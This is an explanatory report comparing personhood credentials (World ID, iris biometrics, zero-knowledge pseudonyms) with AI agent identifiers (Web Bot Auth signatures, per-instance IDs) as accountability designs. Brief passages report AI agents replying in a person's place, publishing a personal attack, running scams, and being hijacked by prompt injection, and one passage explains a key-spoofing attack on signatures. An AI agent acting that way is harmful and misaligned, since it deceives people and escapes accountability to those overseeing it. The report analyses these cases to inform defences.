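# Personhood credentials and AI agent identification as competing governance designs

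## The two proposals and the problem they address

Software now does many things online that only people used to do, and those on the receiving end often can't tell whether they are dealing with a person. Personhood credentials and AI agent identifiers are two proposals for addressing this problem. A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them. Its issuer limits how many each person can have. An agent identifier is a label, signature or number that marks an action as an AI agent's and may point to more information about that agent. Researchers described both in detail in 2024, and companies and governments have since begun to build versions of them.

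An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little supervision. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A program that only sorts photographs has very little agency, while one that plans and books a holiday has much more. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is whoever runs it. Someone who runs a downloaded agent at home to answer their own mail is both principal and operator. When a traveller uses a booking company's agent, the traveller is the principal and the company is the operator. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a label may name only one of them.

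### Why a website can no longer assume a person

The internet has no built-in way for a website to identify its users, and for about thirty years most sites got by without one. According to *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* (DiResta, 2026), they relied on friction to infer that a user was human. They asked users to read distorted letters, checked whether mouse movements looked human, or required a phone number that took some effort to get. Those signals have become less reliable. Language models solve many of the puzzles, image generators produce identity documents good enough to upload, and live video filters let a caller appear with someone else's face.

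In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) attribute the change to two trends that reinforce each other. AI-powered accounts are getting harder to tell from people and cheaper to run in large numbers. Online deception used to need human labour, which limited both its quality and its volume.

The case for either design depends on a site being unable to tell whether a given visitor is a person or an agent, not on agents outnumbering people, so the traffic figures often cited in this debate need careful reading. Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, reported in June that automated software made 57.5 percent of web requests and people 42.5 percent, based on data from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), from a firm that sells protection against bots, puts the automated share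 at just over 53 percent for 2025, up from 51 percent the year before. Both figures count every kind of bot, including the crawlers that search engines have used for decades. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises 2025 data from the security firm Human Security, reports that nearly all AI-driven traffic came from crawlers gathering training data and scrapers collecting material for immediate use. Agents doing browser tasks made up about 1.7 percent of it, though that share has probably grown.

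### Sybil collapse and attribution collapse

DiResta, who also co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, distinguishes two failures, one of which she calls Sybil collapse. When one person can run a thousand convincing agents, any system that treats its participants as distinct, countable individuals stops working, including product ratings, petitions, online votes and public consultations. This failure does not require good AI. Adler and colleagues cite the nearly 18 million bot-generated comments that swamped a 2017 US Federal Communications Commission consultation on net neutrality.

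Attribution collapse is the loss of any way to tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on behalf of a person, or instead of a person. An agent acts as a person when it impersonates someone, who is then a victim. It acts on behalf of a person when it carries out a task they delegated, such as sending a message, and they should answer for it. It acts instead of a person when it substitutes its own judgment for theirs, often without anyone else noticing, and they will probably dispute responsibility for what it did. DiResta gives a mild example from her own group chat, where a member's agent began replying in his place. It admitted to being a bot when asked, and the moderator removed it. In a more serious case, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer while its operator stayed hidden.

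Each failure can happen without the other. If a thousand agents openly name the same principal, it is clear who is responsible for them, but they still distort a poll that counts them separately. A single unlabelled agent has little effect on a poll, but it can defraud someone who then does not know whom to pursue.

### Issuers, holders and verifiers

Both designs work much like driving licences. An issuer checks a person or an agent and grants a credential, which the holder keeps. A verifier, usually a website or online service, asks the holder for the credential and checks it. A government office or a private company might issue a personhood credential. An agent's credential might come from the company that runs the agent, or from the keeper of an agent registry, which is a list that links agent identifiers to facts about the agents, their operators or their principals.

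Digital signatures let the verifier check a credential without contacting the issuer. The signer's computer combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has altered the message since. The signature alone doesn't show who controls the key, so somebody has to vouch for that, which is much of the issuer's job.

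A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a student could prove they are enrolled at a university without giving their name. Similarly, the holder of a personhood credential can prove they have a valid credential from a particular issuer without showing the credential itself, which could otherwise be used to track them across sites.

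A Sybil attack is one actor posing as many separate participants. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a short paper about computer networks that also explains why both designs need an issuer.

### The question each design answers

A personhood credential verifies that a distinct human is present, while an agent identifier shows which AI agent is acting and for whom. People often confuse the two when they talk loosely about "proving who is real."

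If a concert has a limit of four tickets per person, a site that asks for personhood credentials can enforce it without learning anybody's name. A tout with a thousand accounts but one credential can buy only four tickets. However, the site doesn't learn who or what is making the purchase. It could be an AI agent acting for a fan, or for someone who is renting out a credential to the tout. If that agent sends so many requests that the checkout crashes, the credential doesn't show which software sent them or who runs it.

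Now suppose the site asks agents for identifiers instead. It learns that this buyer is a particular shopping agent, run by a company for one of its customers, and it can slow the agent down or complain to the company. But forty such agents might be serving forty fans, or one tout with forty customer accounts, and the site can't tell which from the identifiers unless somebody has checked that each account belongs to a different person. A visitor with no identifier may be a human or an agent whose operator didn't give it one.

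Proponents of both proposals accept this limit. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note that a proof of personhood picks out a unique human anonymously but does not identify AI systems. Adler and colleagues grant that a site will sometimes need to know an agent's specific principal, and that this will probably require a fuller framework.

Identifying an AI agent can mean linking its actions to a human principal or identifying the agent itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, calls the first "thin" identity and the second "thick" identity. A label could give an agent's exact model and version but leave its principal unknown, or it could name a principal who runs two hundred agents without showing which of them misbehaved.

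### Where the ideas came from

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, students at MIT wrote their own the next day, and MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, with every other school under 1,000. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) tell this story to motivate their invention, an automated test that most humans can pass and current programs can't. They tied its security to an unsolved problem in AI, such as reading distorted text, and argued that either the test would hold or whoever broke it would have solved a useful problem. They acknowledged that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually.

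Even an unbroken CAPTCHA wouldn't have made the Slashdot poll reliable, because it shows only that a human is present, and a patient human can pass it five hundred times. Douceur's paper addresses the general problem of how a computer on a network can tell whether two distant participants, known only through their messages, are really two. Without a trusted authority, the computer can only set them a task that one participant couldn't do alone, and the task has to be light enough for the weakest honest participant. Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone can solve a puzzle in the time allowed, a data centre with 10,000 times the computing power can pose as 10,000 phones. Testing newcomers one after another is worse, because the attacker can reuse the same machine for any number of tests. Letting accepted members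 vouch for new ones doesn't help much either, because an attacker with enough accepted identities to supply the required vouchers can approve any number of fakes.

Douceur concludes that a large network needs some central authority to certify that identities are distinct, except under conditions no real network meets. He was writing about computers, but his argument also applies to people because it concerns only what a distant party can prove. One can read a CAPTCHA as a resource test in Douceur's sense, with human attention as the resource. Attackers buy that attention; Adler and colleagues mention bots that send the puzzles to paid humans for a fraction of a cent.

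In line with Douceur's conclusion, personhood credentials rely on an issuer, which checks people at least partly offline. Tobin South, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told MIT News in *3 Questions* that an AI can't turn up at the office that issues driving licences. The design also assumes that AI can't break the cryptography. This is true only while the particular algorithms remain secure, so an issuer has to be ready to replace them.

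Labels for agents have the same problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent under sanction could copy itself and get new credentials, much as a failed company's owners start a new one to shed its debts.

The idea that machines should identify themselves has a separate, more legal history. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposed that every autonomous robot have a legal custodian on file with a national or international authority, similar to car registration. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) called for a law under which an autonomous system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction". The title refers to an 1865 British act that required someone to walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh wanted the duty to apply between machines too, so that a bot negotiating to buy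 a car would be told whether the other party was the dealer or the dealer's bot. His law would reveal only that a machine is present, whereas the custodian proposal would also identify someone to hold responsible. California passed a bot disclosure law in 2018, but DiResta found no reported case of anyone enforcing it.

The modern versions of the two proposals appeared within a few months of each other. *Visibility into AI Agents*, in January 2024, proposed agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* narrowed what each identifier refers to, from an agent to a single running instance, roughly one chat session, and compared the identifier to the tail number of an individual aircraft. *Personhood credentials*, whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and MIT, followed in August.

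### Five tests and a definition

The choice between the designs depends on privacy, exclusion, spoofing, incentives and enforceability. Privacy concerns what each check reveals and to whom. Exclusion concerns who can't get a credential, or an identifier for their agent, and what they lose. Spoofing includes faking, stealing, buying and borrowing credentials or identifiers. Incentives concern why anyone would take part honestly, which is a more serious problem for agents than for people because a site may use a truthful label to turn the agent away. Enforceability concerns which rules an authority can impose when the operator lives abroad or runs the software on a home computer.

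All five bear on accountability, meaning a reliable path from a harmful act to someone who must answer for it and whom a court, regulator or platform can compel to put it right. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from three other things called accountability. Continuous monitoring shows what an agent did, but it can leave the victim with nobody to sue if the actor is anonymous. A public reputation warns future customers but gives no remedy to those already harmed. Preventive controls let some harms through, and those harms still need a remedy. The paper argues that for fraud, injury or breach of contract, only attribution carries legal force, and that attribution requires linking the act to the agent and the agent to a definite legal principal. He, Shan and colleagues helped to build China's national identity layer for agents, which supplies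 both links, so this argument favours their own system. Their narrow point about legal remedy still seems right. They also warn that a definite principal may be a front for whoever is really responsible.

Adler and colleagues use "accountability" more loosely. If an agent backed by a personhood credential does harm and its principal fails to deal with it, the site can suspend that principal's credential, and the same person can't return under a new name. They count this as a form of accountability, and it is an attractive one because the principal stays anonymous. It may well be enough for fake reviews. But a buyer whom an agent has cheated out of $500 can't recover the money from a suspended pseudonym, and Adler and colleagues concede that suing a principal requires identifying one, which a personhood credential alone doesn't do.

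An agent identifier doesn't automatically make an agent's operator traceable either. A label reading only "AI agent" doesn't help a cheated buyer find out who was running the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) argues that there is currently no way to trace an agent's harmful behaviour back to its operator, and proposes a way for AI vendors to identify the account behind it. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether emerging agent identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale.

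## How a person obtains and uses a personhood credential

A person obtains a personhood credential once, at enrolment, and can then present it to any site that accepts it. Adler and colleagues set two requirements. Under the credential limit, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, so it must check at enrolment whether an applicant already has one. It must also make credentials expire, or recheck their holders periodically, so that a stolen or sold credential doesn't work forever. Under unlinkable pseudonymity, a site identifies each holder only by a per-service pseudonym, a code that stays the same for that holder at that site. Nobody can match this code with the holder's codes at other sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

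The limit applies to each issuer separately, so someone who enrols with three issuers can open three accounts at a site that accepts all of them. Adler and colleagues chose this design because, with only one issuer, anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential, and the issuer would gain a lot of power. They argue that a person with three credentials does far less damage than a person with a hundred. That seems right for product reviews, but even a few extra votes per person could change the result of a close vote.

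### What an issuer checks

An issuer can base a credential on a government document, a body measurement, the word of other people, or a device. This basis is called the credential's root of trust. All four give some evidence that the applicant is a person, but they differ a lot in how well they show that the person hasn't enrolled before.

An issuer that accepts a government document relies mostly on identity checks the state has already made. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and photograph, digitally signed by the state. Checking that signature is much safer than accepting a photo of the document, which AI could have faked. The issuer then marks the passport number as used, without recording which credential it granted, and refuses the number if it comes up again. The credential limit can therefore be no more reliable than the state's records.

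World, an iris-scanning identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that documents can't support a worldwide limit of one credential per person. Its white paper, which World DAO's *Solving PoP at scale* reproduces, points out that people move and renew their documents, often getting new numbers. Two different kinds of document also contain too little information to show reliably that they belong to the same person. World has an interest in this conclusion. The objection is also much weaker within a single country that gives every resident a permanent tax number.

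A biometric check measures part of the body, such as an iris or a fingerprint, and compares it with the measurements of everyone already enrolled. It is the only root that tests uniqueness without relying on somebody else's records, and it also works for people without official papers. However, the issuer has to trust the scanner, because a tampered one could submit scans of irises that don't exist. World has published the design of its scanner, but Adler and colleagues note that this doesn't fully settle whether a given device is sound.

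With vouching, the issuer checks an initial group of people in some other way, and they then confirm that newcomers are real. This is good evidence that a newcomer exists, but it doesn't reliably show that they have enrolled only once. If a man's relatives vouch for him in one place and his chess club vouches for him in another, he can end up with two credentials even though nobody has lied. The issuer could add a biometric check to catch duplicates, but that may drive away people who chose vouching to avoid biometrics.

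Device checks rely on a secure chip that can prove a request comes from a genuine phone. An issuer can allow one credential per chip, but anyone who buys fifty cheap phones can then get fifty credentials. Adler and colleagues conclude that hardware identifiers, like phone numbers and email addresses, aren't scarce enough to show that their holders are distinct people. World's developer guide, Worldcoin's *Core Concepts*, rated World's phone check "medium" and its iris check "strong".

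Secure chips are more useful after enrolment, because they make a credential harder to copy. But Green (2026) warns in *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* that the chips in the cheapest phones are often poor. A scheme that depends on secure chips is only as secure as the weakest phone it accepts, since anyone who cracks one chip can make any number of copies of the credential.

### How many people an iris check can tell apart

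Biometric systems make two kinds of error. In a false match, the system mistakes one person for another and refuses an honest applicant. In a missed match, it fails to recognise someone who has enrolled before and gives them a second credential. False matches become more of a problem as a system grows, because it compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled.

Suppose that comparing two different people gives a false match with probability f, that N people have enrolled, and that the comparisons are independent. A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f, and all N of them do so with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that the system wrongly refuses an honest newcomer is therefore:

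1 − (1 − f)^N

This is close to f × N when that product is small. With hypothetical figures of one in a billion for f and 20 million for N, the chance is about 2%. If N grows to a billion and f stays the same, the chance rises to 63%.

World DAO's copy of the white paper sums the same formula over everyone who has applied. The total number of refusals is roughly f × N²/2, so with the illustrative figures the system would have turned away about 200,000 honest people by the time it reached 20 million.

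Whether a biometric can work at this scale depends on how small f can be. Daugman (2023), in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, calculates f for the iris code, a 2,048-bit string that represents the pattern of one iris. Codes from two different eyes disagree on about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would, while two codes from the same eye disagree on far fewer. The system declares a match when the share of disagreeing bits is below some threshold. Neighbouring bits tend to resemble each other, so a code has only as much randomness as about 245 independent tosses, but that is still enough to make a false match very rare.

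The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how rare false matches are, using 1.2 trillion comparisons between two groups of people who lived far apart. Daugman reports that NIST found one false match in 2 billion comparisons with a threshold of 30%, and one in 40 billion with a threshold of 28%. At those rates, a system with 20 million people enrolled would wrongly refuse about 1% of newcomers with the 30% threshold and about 0.05% with the 28% threshold.

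Faces are far less distinctive than irises. Daugman takes one false match in a thousand as a good benchmark for face recognition. At that rate, a system with only 5,000 people enrolled would refuse more than 99% of honest newcomers. The algorithms in the NIST tests he cites failed completely to distinguish identical twins, whose irises differ as much as strangers' irises do.

Daugman calculates that requiring both eyes to match would bring f down to about one in 10^20, which is low enough for the whole human population. No test could make enough comparisons to confirm this figure directly. It is extrapolated from single eyes and assumes that a person's two irises are almost independent. But India has already enrolled 1.4 billion people in its national identity programme, comparing every new applicant with all the existing ones.

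A stricter threshold also causes more missed matches. Daugman considers the trade worthwhile, because cutting false matches by a factor of 10,000 less than doubles the missed ones. Results on images collected in the field are less favorable. In 2018 NIST tested 46 algorithms, and the most accurate of them, using both eyes, missed about 1 in 150 people who were in a database of 160,000, at a setting that allowed a false match in 1 of every 1,000 searches. By the formula above, that setting gives an f of about 6 in a billion. An issuer using it would refuse about 12% of newcomers once 20 million people had enrolled. To avoid that, the issuer would have to choose a stricter setting and let more people enrol twice.

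Algorithms have improved since then. Biometric Update's *As iris biometrics takes on greater prominence Neurotechnology touts NIST results* reports a two-eye miss rate of about 1 in 300 for one company's newer algorithm, though at a looser setting that allows one false match per 100 searches. All these rates come from NIST's tests of submitted algorithms, so they are only a rough guide to how World's scanner performs.

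### Presenting the credential

After enrolment, the holder needs to prove to a site that they have a credential without showing which one. Green compares this to a club where someone at the door checks guests' IDs and gives them wristbands, so the bartender sees only the wristband. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed a digital equivalent in the 1980s.

In Chaum's design, each credential has a random serial number, which the issuer signs without seeing. A site checks the signature and rejects any number it has already received. If all credentials were identical, a thief could copy one for many bots and no site could tell the copies apart. The design protects privacy well, but each credential can be used only once, and Green estimates that a typical user could need thousands a day if credentials replaced ordinary login cookies.

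A personhood credential can avoid this by having the holder's phone compute a different number for each site. The phone picks a long random secret, s, and keeps it. At enrolment it runs s through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. It sends the result to the issuer, which adds it to a public list of valid credentials. When the holder signs up at a site, the phone computes:

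pseudonym = hash(s, service name)

The phone sends this pseudonym to the site with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret whose hash is on the issuer's list and that it used the same secret to make the pseudonym. A single proof has to cover both facts, because otherwise a holder could prove that they have a valid credential and then attach any pseudonym they liked, including a new one for every account. The proof can also incorporate a random number that the site has just sent, which stops anyone from recording the proof and reusing it.

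Phones can generate the proofs themselves. In World's published tests, its proof software took two to three seconds on an iPhone SE and under 30 seconds on a low-end Android phone, according to Unchained's *World opens ProveKit to developers letting phones prove age without sharing IDs*.

Suppose Ruth uses her passport to enrol with an issuer that has 2 million members. She then joins a restaurant review site and signs a petition on another site. Her phone computes the pseudonym 7f3a… for the review site and c19e… for the petition site.

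| Who | What they can see | What they can't work out from the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Ruth's passport details at enrolment, and the public list of 2 million hashes | Which sites she uses, or her pseudonym at any of them |
| Review site | The pseudonym 7f3a…, and that it belongs to one of the 2 million members | Her name, which hash is hers, or whether she signed the petition |
| Petition site | The pseudonym c19e…, and that it belongs to one of the 2 million members | Her name, which hash is hers, or whether she reviews restaurants |

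If Ruth tries to open a second review account, her phone can only produce 7f3a… again, and the site rejects her. If she posts fake reviews, the site can block 7f3a…, and she can't use the same credential to return under another name. If the two sites compare their records, they find two unrelated strings. The issuer can't help them connect the strings, even if it recorded which hash came with Ruth's passport, because computing either pseudonym requires s.

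Ruth's privacy depends on a few conditions. Her phone has to choose s, because an issuer that chose it could compute her pseudonym for any site. The sites have to use different service names, or she will have the same pseudonym at both. The issuer also needs many members, since a proof that she is one of twelve people doesn't hide her very well. Even then, the credential can't prevent ordinary tracking. Adler and colleagues note that sites can often recognise a visitor by their browser, and Ruth may well give both sites the same email address.

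A lost or broken phone is harder to deal with. If Ruth's phone breaks and she enrols again with a new secret, all her pseudonyms change. She can no longer show that the review account is hers, and if the site had blocked her, the block no longer works. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a simple protection against theft, but if every renewal came with a new secret, blocked users could return after each one. An issuer could back up the secret, but then it could also compute the pseudonyms.

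### World ID, the largest working example

World ID is the largest deployed system of this kind. Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it, describes the process in its *Privacy Policy* (2026). An app on the person's phone generates the secret. The person then visits an Orb, a round scanner about the size of a football, which photographs their face and eyes. Software on the Orb checks that it is scanning a living human rather than a screen and converts the eye images into an iris code.

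To check uniqueness, the system splits the iris code into random-looking pieces and sends them to computers run by separate organisations, including universities. These computers jointly compare the new pieces with those from earlier scans, without reassembling anyone's code. If they find no match, the hash of the person's secret goes on a public list. The Orb sends signed and encrypted copies of the images to the phone and deletes its own. Sites that request a World ID receive a proof and a pseudonym, but no images or iris codes.

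World calls the pseudonym a nullifier. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*, a guide for developers who use World ID, explains that the same person gets a different nullifier for each action, even on the same site. A site that runs two polls can therefore stop people from voting twice in either poll without learning which votes in the two polls came from the same person.

World originally made its nullifiers with a plain hash of the holder's secret and the context, as World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes. Version 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced credentials tied to one device with accounts that have replaceable keys and that people can recover and use on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A group of outside computers now helps compute the nullifiers, as the documentation for World's code shows (docs.rs,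 *Module nullifier*).

IPTF, a privacy group in the Ethereum blockchain project, explains how a group of computers can help a phone make a nullifier. The phone disguises its input and sends it to the computers. Each computer applies its share of a secret key, and the phone combines the answers and removes the disguise. A nullifier made this way can depend on a permanent account instead of a secret that the holder might lose, which can keep a blocked user from getting a fresh start by replacing their phone. The drawback is that users have to trust the group. No computer has the whole key, but enough of them working together could rebuild it and test guesses about who is behind a nullifier.

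Version 4.0's nullifiers are also single-use. A site can record one at sign-up to prevent a second account, but it needs another way to recognise the person when they return, such as an ordinary login.

Figures for World's size vary because many people with a World ID have never had a scan. Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, reported in July that more than 39 million people had joined and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. It also reported more than 475 million proofs since the 2023 launch. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reported a similar gap in April 2025, with 26 million IDs and 12.35 million people verified. The smaller number matters here because only those people have passed the iris check. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported about 1.1 million users in North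 America. Since October 2026, people in more than 150 countries have been able to download the World ID app, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that they still need an Orb to get its "Proof of Human".

World first attracted users by giving cryptocurrency to anyone who agreed to a scan, and regulators in several countries have since ordered it to stop scanning or delete data. In 2026 it turned to businesses. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) lists integrations with Zoom, the signature service Docusign, the login company Okta and the dating app Tinder. Axios also mentions a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified humans.

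World ID for Zoom, which became generally available to business customers in October, adds a face check to video calls to try to prevent deepfake impersonation. As an example of the threat, World often cites the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a call on which every other participant was a deepfake. The service compares the face image that the Orb took, a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, a badge saying "Human" appears on the participant's video (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*).

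Roberts (2026) writes in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that the badge shows participants are who they claim to be. That claim goes further than the comparison Torpey describes, which involves faces but no names. A fraudster who appears with a finance director's face should fail the check, because the face on the call wouldn't match the fraudster's own Orb image. But a fraudster who had enrolled honestly and appeared with their own face could pass while using the director's name. Colleagues who knew the director would notice, but a new supplier might not. To prevent this, an employer has to link each badge to a known member of staff.

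There is still little evidence that financial firms want this. World announced the Zoom product in a set of tools for banks, but Torpey reports that it named no bank as a customer. Its first partners included Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, and Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had bought World's cryptocurrency. Some of the firms plan to keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees.

### What the credential doesn't show

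A personhood credential shows that a distinct person enrolled and that whoever is presenting it now has access to that person's secret. It doesn't reveal the person's name, age or nationality. A site that needs those details has to ask for a different credential, and the holder may lose some anonymity by presenting it.

A personhood credential doesn't show that its holder is honest. Enrolment doesn't test character, so a dishonest person who passes the eye scan gets a credential like everyone else.

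A personhood credential doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent is currently operating an account. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a single dating profile and then hands it to an AI agent to run a romance scam. They argue that the scammer will do less harm with one profile than with hundreds, which is probably true, but the people the agent writes to will still think they are talking to a human. A holder might also sell or lend a credential to a stranger, who could use it in the same way.

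Checking the holder's face more often reduces this problem. World's app can compare a selfie with the image from the Orb, on the phone, before it makes a proof. But an agent can still take over as soon as the site has let the holder in. On Zoom, one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. A site could ask for a selfie before every message, but few users would accept that, and a person could still pass the check and paste in text that an agent wrote. World is developing separate proofs for agents that act on behalf of verified people.

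## How an AI agent is labelled, signed and registered

A website needs an agent identifier to determine whether it is dealing with an AI agent, and which one. The weakest kind is a statement in a chat window, which anyone can type. Stronger kinds add a cryptographic signature, facts about the particular agent, or an entry in a registry. These let the website check more, but they all need the cooperation of the agent's operator.

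### Notices and self-declared names

The simplest measure is a notice such as "You are talking to an AI assistant." The operator writes it, and the reader cannot verify it. If the notice is honest, the reader learns that software is producing the messages, but not whose software it is or whom it acts for. The reader can't infer anything from a missing notice. Some laws now require notices, but a notice helps only a human reader, and agents spend much of their time dealing with other computers as they fetch pages and fill in forms.

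An AI agent can identify itself to a website in the User-Agent header, a line of information that browsers and agents send when they request a page. The header names the software making the request. A site can search its logs for that name, or list it in robots.txt, a file in which the site asks particular bots to stay away from particular pages. However, the sender chooses the name, so it can give the name of any other software.

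Names can also be uninformative without any intent to deceive. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent running inside an ordinary browser may need to keep the browser's name so that pages display properly.

Sites therefore often check the name against the IP address, the number that shows where on the internet a request came from. If an operator publishes the addresses its agent uses, a site can reject a request that has the right name but the wrong address. This works badly for agents on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that a bot loses its reputation with sites when it has to change address. A bot that shares an address can also be blocklisted because of what another user of that address did. An operator could agree a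 password with each site instead, but that is impractical for an agent that might visit any site.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth replaces an AI agent's self-declared name with one that a site can verify. The protocol is being developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A September 2026 draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google describes how it works.

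Suppose a company called Larkin runs a shopping agent, and a customer sends the agent to look for boots at an online shoe shop.

1. Larkin generates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a small file, called a directory, at a reserved address on its own domain.
2. The agent prepares its request for the boots page and adds three headers. One gives the address of Larkin's domain. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the signature begins and expires, and an ID for the key, which is a hash of the key itself. The last contains the signature.
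3. The shop reads Larkin's address from the request and fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file comes from that domain.
4. The shop finds the key with the matching ID and uses it to check the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory so that it doesn't have to fetch the file for every request.
5. The shop decides what to do with the request.

Many sites leave signature checks to a company that handles their traffic. Akamai, for example, checks the bot's signature and then applies the site's own policy, which may be to allow, challenge, delay or block the bot.

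If Larkin's directory is offline, the shop may be unable to check the signature. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this as a separate result, neither a pass nor a failure. Otherwise, an outage at Larkin could make all its agents look like impostors.

The shop also has to store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key on their own domain and send the shop a signed request, so that the shop fetches and stores the key. The fraudster could then sign a second request with the same key but give Larkin's address. Looking up the key by ID alone, the shop would recognise it, skip the fetch and attribute the request to Larkin. Larkin couldn't detect this, because the shop would never contact Larkin's directory.

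### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published on Larkin's domain signed the listed parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If the shop blocks that domain, the fraudster can set up another. Meunier and Major accept this, because their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". The protocol protects Larkin from impostors and lets the shop build a history with Larkin.

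The signature only has to cover the name of the site and the address of the agent's directory. A signature that covers nothing else isn't tied to a particular page or action, so anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. An operator can limit reuse further by having the signature also cover the page address, the type of request and a hash of any content the agent sends. The hash matters for accountability because, if Larkin's agent orders forty pairs of boots, a signature that doesn't cover the order itself is poor evidence of what the agent ordered.

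Stolen keys are another weakness, because the protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately. Larkin can delete a stolen key from its directory, but a shop that has stored a copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until it refreshes that copy. With the draft's sample directory, that can take a day.

Most web requests aren't signed, and Meunier and Major stress that a site can't infer from a missing signature that the sender is a bot, a human or someone trying to hide. Sites therefore can't rely on Web Bot Auth to detect agents whose operators want to keep them hidden.

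The charter of the IETF's working group, *Web Bot Auth* (2025), covers search crawlers, web archivers, crawlers that collect AI training data, and AI agents that act for end users. It excludes methods for telling non-participating bots from other visitors, reputation scores for bots, and authentication of the end user. The charter doesn't mention proof of personhood by name, but the last exclusion rules it out in practice, since a personhood credential shows that the end user is a distinct person. Meunier and Major's draft likewise excludes both human users and anonymous authentication. A site that wants to know which agent is visiting and whether a distinct person is behind it will need a second system for the person.

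The standard is also behind schedule. The IETF group's page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, lists April 2026 as the target for submitting the technical specifications for approval, but the protocol was still a working draft in September.

People disagree about how much a site needs to know about who runs a bot. Nottingham notes that a site doesn't need to know this to slow down a bot that sends too many requests. A site that admits only bots on an approved list needs some link to a real-world identity. Some participants worry that if authentication becomes standard, sites will start to demand it from every bot, which would make it harder for new bots to get started.

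A signature also identifies a whole service. If Larkin has a million customers and signs all their agents' requests with the same key, the shop can't tell from the signature which customer's agent is causing trouble. It may have to block all of them or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem. A partial solution is a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). That would spare Larkin's other customers, but one account can still run several agents.

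### An identifier for one running agent

Chan and colleagues attach each ID to one instance, roughly a single chat session, because two instances of the same system can behave very differently. Their users may have given them different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one with a prompt injection, text written to make an AI system follow the attacker's instructions.

An ID in this framework consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier could be a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are facts about the instance or its system, which the ID can contain or link to. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with a system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. An ID could also include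 safety certifications. Chan and colleagues would include information about the user only for high-stakes uses, such as an agent that works with critical infrastructure.

Before you let someone else's agent handle sensitive information, you might want to know that nobody has hijacked it. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a trusted third party could search the agent's history for prompt injections and add a certificate to its ID if it finds none. They recognise that this raises a privacy problem, because the third party would have to see the whole history.

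In another example, a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps using different AI companies, and has each of them phone victims. The telephone company records a sub-agent's ID with each call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then, with the AI companies' help, to the scammer. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get the same result by tracing IP addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. A scammer could also choose companies that don't issue IDs, or run the agents without involving any company.

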